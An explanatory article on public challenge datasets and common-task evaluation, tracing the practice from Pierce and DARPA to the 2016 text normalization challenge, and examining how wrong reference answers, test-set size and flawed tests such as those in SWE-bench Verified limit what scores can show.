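# Public challenge datasets: how shared data, fixed splits and common scoring test rival modelling claims, and what an unbeaten baseline means

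## What a public challenge dataset is and how the practice began

A public challenge dataset is data that researchers release with a fixed division into parts, a program for scoring answers and a result for others to beat. Researchers in speech and language processing took up the practice in the second half of the 1980s, and those in computer vision and machine learning now work in much the same way. Many challenges only rank systems, but others test a claim about methods. Richard Sproat and Navdeep Jaitly issued such a challenge in 2016 to find out whether neural networks alone could learn text normalization, the conversion of written forms such as "6ft" into the words a speaker would say, "six feet".

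A challenge usually consists of:

- a task, which fixes what goes into a system and what should come out;
- data, meaning examples of the input, each with a reference answer that counts as correct;
- a split of the data into training, development and test sets;
- a scoring script, the program that compares a system's output with the reference answers and returns a score;
- a baseline, the result that the issuers report and that new methods have to beat;
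- release terms, the conditions on which other people may use the data;
- rules of entry, which cover what entrants may use besides the released data, how often they may submit and what they must disclose.

### One entry from download to score

Suppose a group releases 1,000 written phrases, each paired with the words a speaker would say. Systems learn from a training set of 800 phrases. Entrants use a development set of another 100 to choose between versions of a system, and the last 100 form the test set, which determines the final score. The group's baseline is a lookup table that returns the most frequent reading of each written form in the training set. The table gets 88 of the 100 test phrases right.

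An entrant accepts the release terms, downloads the files and trains three versions of a neural network on the 800 training phrases. The versions get 85, 92 and 89 phrases right on the development set. She keeps the second, runs it on the test phrases and passes its output to the scoring script. For "6ft", the script gives a point for "six feet" and nothing for "six foot". Her score is 90, two more than the baseline's. She reports it, describing her method if the rules require that, and the organisers add it to the leaderboard, a public ranking of entries by score. If no entry had got more than 88 phrases right, the baseline would have been unbeaten.

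The split matters because a system tends to do better on data that helped to shape it. A program that only stored the 800 training phrases would get all of them right and might fail on every new one. The development score of 92 is probably a little too high as well, since the entrant picked the version that did best on those 100 phrases. The test score of 90 is a fair estimate as long as the test phrases played no part in building or choosing the system.

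In this example the entrant scores her own output. Organisers can instead keep the test answers to themselves, as Netflix did in 2006 when it offered $1 million for predicting how its subscribers would rate films. The company held back about three million ratings, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021, *Datasets*). Researchers call a challenge a shared task when it runs to a timetable, usually with a workshop at the end where entrants compare their methods. In a speech recognition challenge announced on LINGUIST List (2020), teams registered, received training and development data, and had a set development period.

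### Rankings and modelling claims

The *OpenASR20 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the goal of that 2020 challenge as assessing the state of the art in speech recognition for languages with few resources. From the start, researchers also used MNIST, a 1998 set of handwritten digit images, to compare methods. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website, and a snapshot from February 1999 lists 28 method variants with their error rates. Neither project began with a claim that the scores could disprove. According to Barocas and colleagues, this is normal in machine learning, where people do not collect datasets to test a specific scientific hypothesis.

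A modelling claim is a claim that a kind of method can, or cannot, do a task under stated conditions. Testing such a claim requires more than ranking entries. Suppose the group released the 1,000 phrases to test whether a network can learn the readings from examples alone. An entrant adds a hand-written grammar for numbers and measures to her network and gets 99 phrases right. She goes to the top of the leaderboard, but her entry doesn't test the claim, because her network didn't rely on examples alone. The issuers therefore have to decide which methods count, what help entrants may use and what score would amount to doing the task. They also need data with enough of the cases on which they expect the method to fail, since almost any method would pass a test made up of easy phrases. A benchmark that only ranks entries can leave most of this undecided, because any set of scores can be put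 in order.

### Pierce's complaint

The practice began as a way to make a discredited field fundable again. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, did the most to discredit it. In 1966 he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which examined machine translation in the United States. According to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), the committee found that there were enough human translators to meet demand, that readers worked more slowly from machine output and understood less of it, and that correcting the output cost more than having a person do the translation. The committee favoured supporting computational linguistics as a science, but did not expect that to improve machine translation.

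Three years later Pierce criticized speech recognition in a much ruder letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". Liberman (2015) quotes it at length in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*. Pierce compared people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who build an elaborate system that does very little or fails in some obscure way. "No simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained," he wrote. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He offered "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor" as an explanation for the field's continued funding.

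Pierce also claimed in the letter that no machine could type out whatever people said to it unless it had the intelligence and knowledge of language of a native speaker. The field was badly placed to test such a modelling claim, then or for a long time afterwards. As late as 1983, by Liberman's count, none of the 34 presentations at the first Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing used a published dataset or a formal evaluation metric.

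Pierce's letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until the Japanese telephone company NTT sent over a researcher named Itakura, according to 古井 (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that borrows the letter's title, *Whither Speech Recognition?* Accounts of the damage to machine translation vary. Cieri and colleagues quote a historian who put the gap in US research at more than a decade, while Liberman puts the gap in funding at more than twenty years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried speech recognition again in the early 1970s with a programme built on the artificial intelligence methods of the day. The programme had a reputation as a failure, and DARPA cut it off after three years, then stayed out of the field for about ten years.

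### DARPA's return and the common task method

By the mid-1980s many research managers shared Pierce's view, although many people also thought the technology was needed and feasible in principle. Liberman credits the solution to Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency. Wayne's plan addressed both of Pierce's objections. To guard against glamour and deceit, a neutral agency would score every system on shared data with a measure fixed in advance. To make sure the work produced knowledge, participants would have to reveal their methods to the sponsor and one another when they presented their results.

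The neutral agency was NIST, then still called the National Bureau of Standards. David Pallett, who worked there, had made the technical case in 1985 for testing speech recognisers on widely available recordings with documented procedures. He conceded that no test could yet characterise a recogniser completely, but argued that such tests gave useful benchmarks, while tests on private recordings gave "little objective information on system performance".

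Wayne's part in the restart is less clear than the usual story suggests. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, credits him with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s, and Liberman dates the idea to 1985. But Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held that February, names Commander Allen Sears as the programme's manager. Sears announced at the workshop that Pallett would manage performance evaluation and data collection. According to AI Magazine (2020), Wayne was a DARPA programme manager from 1988 to 1992 and from 2001 to 2005. He may well have shaped the plan before he ran the programme, but others were already putting shared data and outside scoring in place by early 1986.

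Researchers came to call this arrangement the common task method. Many teams work in parallel on the same data towards the same measurable goals, and a neutral party tests them at regular intervals. Liberman's outline of a DARPA common task has the same parts as a present-day challenge. The organisers first drew up and published a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, in consultation with researchers. NIST wrote the scoring software and released it with the training and development data at the start of the project, but withheld the test data until the periodic evaluations. Each round ended in a workshop where teams had to describe what they had changed and how much it had affected their scores.

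TIMIT, an early speech corpus that DARPA's 1986 programme paid for, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, about five hours in all. Its makers released a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test sets. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes a single set of recordings used to test both systems tuned to one speaker and systems meant to work for anyone.

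Others had run research this way before DARPA. Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s, as Church and Hestness (2019) point out in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting machine learning datasets online, and researchers used them to compare their results with earlier findings. DARPA went further as a sponsor by making the tests a condition of the work and paying for them year after year.

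### Funders and researchers

According to Church, a fixed measure reassured funders enough to start funding because a team could no longer explain away a poor score, and to continue it because a sponsor could plot the scores over time and show the plot to the people who controlled the budget. Church and Hestness even argue that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. These judgements come from people close to the events. Church helped to lead the turn to data-driven methods, and Liberman had taken part in DARPA's language programmes since the mid-1980s. Still, the motive they describe also appears in a symposium abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), which describes common tasks as having begun as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

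Followers of Pierce saw at once that the protection had a limit. By Liberman's account, they objected that "you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." A score from a neutral party shows how well a system did on the test, but it cannot show that the goal is achievable.

Many researchers also objected that the programme was like first grade, where "you're told exactly what to do, and then you're tested over and over". The official tests came twice a year, but the scoring software was public and ran automatically, so teams could also use it privately after every change to their systems. Researchers who had objected to the official tests were soon testing themselves every hour. Liberman and Church both consider this a benefit of the method, because it let teams improve by many small steps.

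Resistance to evaluation faded within about a decade. Church and Hestness remember it as "a tough sell" and recall that few papers in the field had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. By then Church had begun to think the change had gone too far and left little room for other kinds of work.

*A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) lists ten funded groups on the spoken language side and adds that AT&T took part in the evaluations voluntarily, without DARPA funding. The spoken language teams worked with one corpus of commands and queries read aloud and another of spontaneous questions about air travel that volunteers had put to a simulated system. On the written language side, systems had to fill in database templates from Navy messages and, later, news reports. DARPA was just beginning its work on machine translation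 that year, 25 years after the ALPAC report.

### The Linguistic Data Consortium

The method depended on data that every team could get, but by the early 1990s access to data had become its weak point. The people who made corpora often kept them to themselves, or shared them unevenly and on inconsistent terms. Cieri and colleagues quote a 1993 warning that even the largest companies could not easily afford all the data they needed, and that smaller companies and universities might drop out of the research almost entirely.

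DARPA put out an open call for an organisation to acquire, look after and distribute such data, and chose the University of Pennsylvania as host. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened there in 1992. DARPA gave it a seed grant on the condition that it learn to support itself from membership and licence fees. Members pay each year and receive the corpora released in that year, which is far more than any of them could produce alone. The consortium only distributed corpora until 1995, when it began to record telephone conversations itself because DARPA's programmes had deadlines and existing suppliers could not easily keep up with demand.

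## Turning a claim about methods into a challenge: text normalization in 2016

By 2016 neural networks had taken over much of speech and language research. A neural network is a program controlled by many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Many researchers felt that a big enough network with enough examples could learn almost any task without anyone writing rules for it. Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, call this the "turn-the-crank" approach and quote an example from Jaitly's earlier work with Alex Graves on a speech recogniser that went straight from audio to text. Graves and Jaitly wrote in *Towards End-To-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) that such networks need "less human effort than traditional approaches" and "generally deliver superior performance", particularly with very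 large amounts of training data.

The challenge applied this view to text normalization by testing the claim that a general network could learn the task from nothing but written phrases aligned with their spoken forms. Sproat and Jaitly thought this unlikely, but Sproat at least had reason to want it to work. In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, Sproat (2022) remembers a "sense of embarrassment" that his group at Google still relied on hand-built grammars. Their approach was much the same as the one he had used at Bell Labs in the mid-1990s, although most of the field had long since switched to machine learning.

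### The task

The example in the 2016 paper is "A baby giraffe is 6ft tall and weighs 150lb." Only "6ft" and "150lb" need converting to spoken form, the second to "one hundred fifty pounds". Both are measures. Other classes of expression include dates, times, sums of money, telephone numbers and fractions, and each is read aloud in its own way. The reading also depends on context. "123" is usually "one hundred twenty three", but in the address "123 King Ave." an American would say "one twenty three".

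Examples of text normalization are scarce. Translation researchers can collect large amounts of text in two languages because people translate what others want to read. But English speakers already know how to read "6ft", so nobody writes "six feet" next to it, and researchers have to make the training data themselves. The cases that need converting are also rare in ordinary text, and listeners expect a machine to get them right. Sproat and Jaitly would accept either "nine hundred twenty" or "nine twenty" for 920, but never "nine hundred thirty".

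In *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) distinguished tolerable from intolerable mistakes more exactly than the 2016 paper, which has only the looser term "silly errors". If a system reads the length of a road, "45 km", as "forty five kilometer", the grammar is wrong but the listener still learns the distance. If it says "thirty five kilometers", the listener cannot work out what the text said. Zhang and colleagues call this an unrecoverable error.

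### Data from Kestrel

Sproat and Jaitly solved the shortage of examples by using a system Google already had. They ran 1.1 billion words of English and 290 million words of Russian from Wikipedia through Kestrel, the text normalization component of Google's speech synthesiser, and used its output as the reference answers. As Ebden and Sproat explain in *The Kestrel TTS text normalization system* (2015), Kestrel first divides the text into tokens and classifies them, then turns them into words. For instance, it recognises "Jan. 1, 2012" as a single date, picks out the month, day and year, and produces "January the first twenty twelve". People wrote most of its rules by hand. Sproat, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Induction of Finite-State Covering Grammars for Text Normalization*, count 9,840 lines of grammar code for English and 13,278 for Russian.

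In the challenge data, each token appears beside its spoken form or a marker that means "leave this alone" or, for most punctuation, "silence". Ninety files were for training, five for development and five for testing. The published scores come from the start of the last test file, about 92,000 English tokens and 93,000 Russian ones. The reference answers include Kestrel's mistakes, and most of the test tokens also occur in the training files.

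### A channel model with a language model

The first of the two neural designs uses one network to find the possible readings of a token and another to choose the one that fits the context. The channel model takes the token's characters and outputs possible readings with their probabilities. For "123" these might be "one hundred twenty three", "one two three" and "one twenty three". The language model has learned which words tend to follow which, and its scores determine which reading is chosen. Both are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward from earlier items.

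Before combining the channel model with the language model, the program prunes the channel model's output. If one word at a position has a very high probability (0.98 by default), the program drops all the alternatives. It also drops words with a probability below 0.05 and keeps no more than five. It then multiplies each remaining word's channel probability by its language model probability to find the best sequence.

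The larger version of this design got 99.3% of English tokens and 98.4% of Russian ones right. But it read "60" as "six" and "£900 million" as "nine hundred million euros", and it got only 64.5% of Russian measures right. Sproat and Jaitly found that the channel model's options included the correct reading for 99.8% of English tokens, so in about two sevenths of the English errors the language model could not pick it. In most of the remaining errors, the language model had to choose between readings that were all good English. If the channel model offers both "twenty seconds" and "twenty kilograms", for example, the surrounding words may suit either.

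### An attention-based network

The other design uses one network for the whole job. Its input is the token's characters and three words on either side, with markers showing where the token begins and ends. It outputs the spoken form one word at a time, using an attention mechanism to weight parts of the input differently for each word. In early trials the network left too many tokens unchanged, because most tokens in the training data needed no conversion. The fix was to train it on only about one in ten of those tokens. Training the English version took five and a half days on eight graphics processors.

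This network did better than the first design in most classes:

| Class | English tokens | English accuracy | Russian tokens | Russian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 92,416 | 99.7% | 93,184 | 99.3% |
| Dates | 2,808 | 99.9% | 1,495 | 97.6% |
| Cardinal numbers | 1,067 | 98.9% | 2,387 | 94.0% |
| Measures | 142 | 98.6% | 409 | 88.3% |
| Money | 36 | 97.2% | 19 | 84.2% |
| Times | 8 | 75.0% | 8 | 75.0% |

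The overall figures are high partly because most tokens are ordinary words or punctuation. A program that left every word unchanged and treated every punctuation mark as silence would have scored about 93% in English and 87% in Russian. The network got 48 of 409 Russian measurements wrong, and 3 of 19 Russian amounts of money. Many of these errors may have been wrong grammatical endings that left the meaning intact, since Russian numbers and units change form with their role in the sentence. Most of the first design's mistakes with Russian numbers were of this kind.

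Other mistakes changed the meaning. The network read "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters", "55th" as "five fifth", and the time "18:00:00Z" as "eighteen hundred cubic minutes". In Russian it turned 750 volts into 750 hectares and 16 gigabytes into 16 hertz. Sproat and Jaitly admit that "2 mA" was the only clear case of a wrong unit in the English test. Their case against the network therefore depends on rare errors, and on the view that even rare ones are unacceptable in a speech system.

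They suspected that networks chose the wrong units because they learn to group words that appear in similar contexts, which is normally a strength. Units all appear after numbers, so a network sometimes substitutes one for another. Machine translation has the same problem. Sproat and colleagues cite a system that translated "I come from Tunisia" into the Japanese for "I'm from Norway". Zhang and colleagues say that nobody fully understands the causes, but they consider two likely. There may be too few examples of a given expression, or the context may favour one output so strongly that the network ignores the input. For example, a network might read the year in "April 12, 908" as "nineteen o eight" because nearly all the dates in its training data have four-digit years.

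### Whether more data would have helped

The claim was about what a network can do with enough data, so the effect of the amount of data matters. Sproat and Jaitly retrained the attention-based network on 11.4 million English tokens and 11.9 million Russian ones, roughly what they thought a small team could label by hand in a few weeks. Overall accuracy was 99.6% in English and 99.4% in Russian, almost the same as before, and accuracy on Russian measure expressions rose from 88.3% to 92.7%. The full English training set was nearly ninety times larger but had brought almost no gain. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the networks with less data trained for a day or two longer.

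A simpler experiment from the same year gave a similar result. In *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization*, Gorman and Sproat trained a network only to read Russian numbers up to one million, using about 22 million examples that each stated the grammatical form. Its error rate on 240,000 new examples was below one in 10,000, but it still read 9801 as 9701. It got the grammatical ending right and the number wrong, though a listener needs the correct number more than the correct ending.

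Both results suggest that more examples of the same kind would not eliminate the errors in these types of network, but they provide little evidence about networks that work differently.

### The finite-state filter

Sproat and Jaitly then tried adding a small amount of hand-written knowledge. They built a finite-state grammar, a set of rules compiled into an automaton that lists the permitted outputs for a given input, to cover only measures and money. It had about 150 lines, half of them mechanical rules that reorder currency expressions, so that "£5" becomes "5£" and can then turn into "five pounds". They paired it with a list of about 450 English money and measure expressions, which shows, for instance, that "kg" can be "kilogram" or "kilograms". To read numbers, they used Gorman and Sproat's method, which infers a language's number grammar from about 300 examples.

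The grammar can be this short because it doesn't have to pick the right reading. It has to include the right reading and exclude the absurd ones, and the network does the choosing. The filter operates during decoding, when the trained network is building its output word by word:

1. The program matches the token against the grammar. If nothing matches, the network carries on alone.
2. If the token matches, the grammar supplies all the permitted readings. For "2 mA" these would be "two milliampere" and "two milliamperes".
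3. For each new word, the program looks up which continuations the grammar permits and gives all other words an infinite cost.
4. The program combines these costs with the network's own scores and keeps the best sequence. A large reward for completing a permitted reading makes it unlikely that the output will stop early at "two".

Suppose that after "two" the network gives "million" a probability of 0.6, "milliamperes" 0.3 and "milliampere" 0.1. Without the filter it would choose "million" and might end up with "two million liters". With the filter, the grammar allows only the singular or plural of the correct unit, and the network chooses "milliamperes" because it is the more probable of the two.

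Zhang and colleagues later pointed out a flaw in how the program combined the two sets of scores. It removed the forbidden words first and then rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the network gives "one two three" and "one twenty three" a probability of 0.4 each, and the probability that the reading ends there is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The complete readings then score 0.2 and 0.36, so "one twenty three" ranks higher. But if the grammar permits only these two readings, nothing else can follow either of them, so rescaling raises both ending probabilities to 1 and the readings tie. Rescaling before removing the forbidden words avoids the problem.

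On the English test, using the network trained on less data, the filter raised accuracy on measures from 97.2% to 99.3% and on money from 97.2% to 100%, a gain of only four tokens. Sproat and Jaitly also tested it on 1,000 English sentences chosen for their measures and sums of money. Accuracy rose from 97.9% to 99.1% on measures and from 96.5% to 97.1% on money. The network had read "£5" as "five" and "11 billion AED", a sum in Emirati dirhams, as "eleven billion danish", and the filter corrected both. The grammar didn't cover most of the measures that the filter failed to correct, such as "7000 hg" (hectograms). In Russian the filter seemed to lower the scores, largely because of errors in the reference answers.

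They took these results as a reason to combine networks with rules. The network was good at choosing between sensible readings but occasionally produced a senseless one, and a short grammar could block many of those. The grammar also took far less work to write than a system like Kestrel, although Kestrel's thousands of lines cover every class and the grammar covers only two. The results support combining the methods in practice, but they can't show that a network would never learn to avoid these errors without help. In the 2016 paper, the researchers describe the problem as unsolved for pure networks, not as intractable.

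### The winning condition

The challenge was to train a purely neural system on the released data that beat the published results for English and Russian. Entrants had to use the same split and scoring scripts. The release page, *text normalization data*, links to a script that reproduces the split. Overall accuracy was already very high, so what mattered was performance on individual classes and, above all, avoiding silly errors. Sproat and Jaitly asked for a system that "would never read £ as dollars or euros", or make any similar substitution.

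The restriction to neural methods ties the challenge to the claim. Kestrel's output was the reference answer for every token, so without the restriction an entrant could have submitted Kestrel and scored 100%. The 2016 paper doesn't define exactly what counts as purely neural. Sproat later partly clarified this by saying that developers can write clean-up rules to correct a network's bad readings, but the resulting system is no longer purely neural. He also restated the aim more simply, as a system that uses only neural methods, handles a language of some complexity such as Russian, and eliminates unrecoverable errors. *An RNN Model of Text Normalization* (Sproat and Jaitly, 2017), the shorter conference version, had already repeated the invitation to others to help solve the problem.

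### Three objections they expected

Sproat and Jaitly expected some readers to call their standard idiosyncratic because it requires a system to get dates right, although dates make up only about 2% of the tokens. They replied that developers of text normalization for speech synthesis had put most of their effort into these classes since the 1970s, because a machine that reads aloud should be able to read "Sep 12, 2014". This is a good answer for speech synthesis, but the verdict depends on the application, since many of the same errors could be tolerable in output that people only skim.

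Sproat and Jaitly conceded that nobody had specifically claimed that a network could learn text normalization from data like these, but they thought the view was "in the air". People had asked colleagues who worked on speech synthesis why it took so much hand labour, when one could surely collect a huge amount of text and speech and learn the mapping. The passage from Graves and Jaitly is weaker support, because they claimed only that networks "generally" do better. Better support came the following year with Char2Wav, a neural system that went directly from written characters to speech, with no separate step for text normalization. Sproat cites it as one of a series of systems that "purported to replace decades of research with a single model".

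The response they most expected was that they had used the wrong kind of model, and that some other architecture or training objective would have solved the problem. They didn't try to refute this, but wrote that the data would be public and that people should try out their clever ideas for themselves. This amounts to admitting that two failed designs cannot settle what neural networks in general can do. It also explains why they issued a challenge, since two researchers could never try every model a critic might propose. Sproat made the same argument six years later, writing that he would be surprised if neural methods never solved the problem, but that answering the challenge required building the system rather than just suggesting a model.

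### Whether a test can show "never"

Anyone can check whether an entry beats the published accuracy on each class. But no number of correct readings can prove that a system never makes a certain kind of error, though one such error would disprove it.

The English test contains only 36 sums of money. If the test items are a random sample, a system that misreads 8% of such expressions in general will still get all 36 right about one time in twenty, because 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with an error rate of up to about 8%. For the 19 sums of money in the Russian test, the limit is about 15%. As a rule of thumb, a perfect score on *n* items is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would require a perfect score on about 30,000 sums of money.

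The scoring script also marks each reading as right or wrong regardless of how bad the mistake is, so "two milliampere" and "two million liters" each count as one error. Zhang and colleagues had to go through their system's errors by hand to find out which were unrecoverable.

A grammar's behaviour is easier to guarantee than a network's because developers can examine the grammar's permitted outputs and see whether "£" can ever lead to "euros". Zhang and colleagues could therefore say that Kestrel never makes certain errors that their networks made, such as reading "but" as "Sunday". Grammars can also be wrong, and one that they induced from data allowed "four grams" for "4 kg", but a developer can find such a fault in the rules and fix it. A developer could check a network's reading of every whole number up to a million, but not in every sentence where the number might occur.

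Sproat thinks the rarity of the errors makes matters worse, since "one can never be quite sure" that a system won't misread a number. That is a sensible reason for caution about using a network in a product, but if winning the challenge requires that a system never make such errors, a system could win without anyone being able to tell. A testable condition would need a maximum rate of unrecoverable errors, a definition precise enough for judges to agree on which errors count, and a test set large enough to measure the rate. The 2016 challenge had none of these. Later researchers have tended to argue about rates anyway. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023), a reply to Sproat, describes errors with large language models as "near non-existent", a lower standard than "never".

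## Reference answers and data splits

Wrong reference answers limit what a score can show. Organisers who want to rule out misreadings rarer than one in 10,000 will not be able to pick them out in a test set where 1% of the answers are wrong. The data split matters too. If most of the test items also appear in the training data, the score shows little about how a system handles new ones.

### Where reference answers come from

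Experts know the conventions of a task, but their time is expensive and they have individual habits. In the Penn Treebank, a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles, annotators marked each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, and their tags vary somewhat from person to person. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) note in *We need to talk about standard splits* that one experienced annotator retagged many of the same articles for a later corpus, OntoNotes. Using one annotator makes the answers more consistent, but a system can then gain points by learning that person's habits.

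Crowdworkers cost less, and organisers often collect several answers for each item and keep the majority answer. The makers of ImageNet, the image collection central to computer vision in the 2010s, combined labels this way. Voting removes many errors but not all. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

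Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed with simulations that a system can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, especially when the annotators are noisy. People often assume this is impossible, but a system that learns from many people's answers can average out their errors and so end up closer to each of them than they are to one another. A score above the human agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that the system is better than people at the task.

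Some benchmarks use a rule to set their reference answers. For example, the designers insert a mistake into a good response and count the altered version as worse. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that such rules and automatic checks were the most common source of wrong answers among the items it flagged. Other wrong answers came from older datasets. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reappear in later benchmarks because their designers assumed the original answers were correct.

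An existing system can produce more reference answers than any team of people could. One of the 2016 challenge's two authors labelled 1,000 English tokens by hand in about seven minutes. At that speed, one person would need more than 60 years of full-time work to label all 1.1 billion words of the English data. But a score against the answers from Kestrel, the system that labelled this data, measures how well an entry imitates Kestrel, so an entry loses a point wherever it improves on Kestrel.

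### Errors that the Russian network learned

This mattered little in English, where a manual check of about 1,000 examples suggested that about 0.1% of the reference answers were wrong. In Russian the figure was 2.1%, yet the attention-based network matched 99.3% of the reference answers.

About 21 of every 1,000 Russian tokens therefore had a wrong reference answer, but the network's output differed from the reference answer on only 7. Even if all 7 differences fell on wrong answers, the network reproduced Kestrel's errors on the other 14, which is at least two thirds of them. With a sample of about 1,000, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.2%, but even at 1.4% the network would have reproduced at least half of the errors.

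The network could learn these errors because many of them, unlike random slips, followed a pattern in the training data. In the largest group, Kestrel read years as cardinal numbers where Russian needs ordinals, as if an English system said "two" for "second". Kestrel also supplied the test answers, so the scoring script counted the network's output as correct when it repeated these errors.

The same figures show that the score is a poor measure of correct readings. The network got 28 tokens in 1,000 wrong if all 7 disagreements were its own mistakes, and 14 if it was right in all 7 cases, so its true accuracy was between 97.2% and 98.6%. Kestrel's was about 97.9%, so the network may have been better or worse than the system it learned from. An entry that read every Russian token correctly would have scored about 97.9%, lower than both published networks.

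Errors in the data also explain the poor Russian results of the finite-state filter, the short grammar that blocks absurd readings. Sproat and Jaitly tested it on Russian measures and sums of money that had not occurred in training. Accuracy on measures fell from 87.7% without the filter to 85.6% with it. They found that 34 of the 50 cases the filter had apparently made worse contained a normal measure for which the reference answer was silence.

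Most of the other cases began with a grammatical mistake on Wikipedia. One contributor had put the wrong ending on the word for "dollars" in "47,292 dollars". Kestrel silently corrected it, and the network learned to do the same. With the filter on, the network read the ending as written and was marked wrong. Sproat and Jaitly thought reading the text as written was arguably right, since a speech system shouldn't correct the grammar of what it reads.

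If the filtered readings were right in the 34 cases, correcting those answers alone would reverse the result, giving an accuracy of about 84.7% without the filter and 88.6% with it. Sproat and Jaitly also report 67 cases in which the filter clearly helped, such as "10 kN" (ten kilonewtons), which the network alone had read as "ten kiloliters". These counts are hard to reconcile with the scores, because 67 gains and 50 losses should have raised accuracy even before any corrections. Still, the measured drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the filter failed.

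### Tests that reject correct solutions

Answers that people produced for another purpose can cause similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI models' programming ability, takes its problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes a set of tests, including those the developers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and in August 2024 released 500 that passed the review as the Verified set.

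By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They judged that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

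In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. The developers of pylint, a program that checks Python code, had added a function named `get_annotation` in one fix, and the tests required that name. The problem description didn't mention the name, so a correct fix that didn't use it would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

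OpenAI picked these problems because a model had trouble solving them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, and there may be others outside the audit. If no model could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. Models trained on the fixes could score higher, and OpenAI also found signs of such training.

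OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. An outside audit of the full set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI also found tests so lenient that they let incomplete fixes pass. The errors from lenient and strict tests may partly cancel out in the total score, but that doesn't make the total a better guide to which problems a model can solve.

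The 2016 data has only one reference answer for each item, so scoring against it can mark acceptable answers wrong, as an overly strict test does. If Kestrel reads 920 as "nine hundred twenty", an entry that reads it as "nine twenty" loses a point, even though Sproat and Jaitly would accept that reading.

### Ranking systems with noisy answers

Moritz Hardt, a benchmark researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has argued that wrong reference answers do less harm than people think when the aim is to rank systems. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) considered an organiser who wants to find the better of two classifiers on a yes-or-no task and can pay for a fixed number of labels. With 3,000 labels, she could have three people label each of 1,000 items and take the majority, or have one person label each of 3,000 items. They proved that single labels are better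 when the budget is large enough. They have no proof for smaller budgets, but they searched more than four billion combinations of settings and found no exceptions.

As a rough calculation, suppose each label is right with probability *q* and the better classifier's true lead is *ε*. If the label errors are independent of the classifiers' errors, the expected lead on the test set is (2*q* − 1)*ε*, which is smaller than the true lead but still positive if the labellers do better than chance. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item multiplies the expected lead by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

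The result depends on where the label errors fall. Let *B* be the share of items that only the better system gets right and *W* the share that only the worse system gets right. If the labels are correct with probability *q*<sub>b</sub> on the items in *B* and *q*<sub>w</sub> on those in *W*, the expected lead is:

(2*q*<sub>b</sub> − 1)*B* − (2*q*<sub>w</sub> − 1)*W*

Suppose *B* is 6% and *W* is 4%, so the better system's true lead is two points. If 80% of the labels are right on both kinds of item, its expected lead falls to 1.2 points, but it still ranks first. If the labels are right on 60% of the items in *B* and 90% of those in *W*, the better system is expected to score two points below the other. Collecting more items with the same label error rates would not correct this ranking and would make the organiser more confident in it.

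Something similar happened with the Russian filter. The reference answers were wrong on many of the items that the filtered network got right, and the network without the filter had learned the same wrong answers. Dorner and Hardt's proof doesn't cover text normalization, which has far more than two possible outputs, and they describe extending it to several classes as an open problem. But they name the exception that applies here, label noise that favours the worse system.

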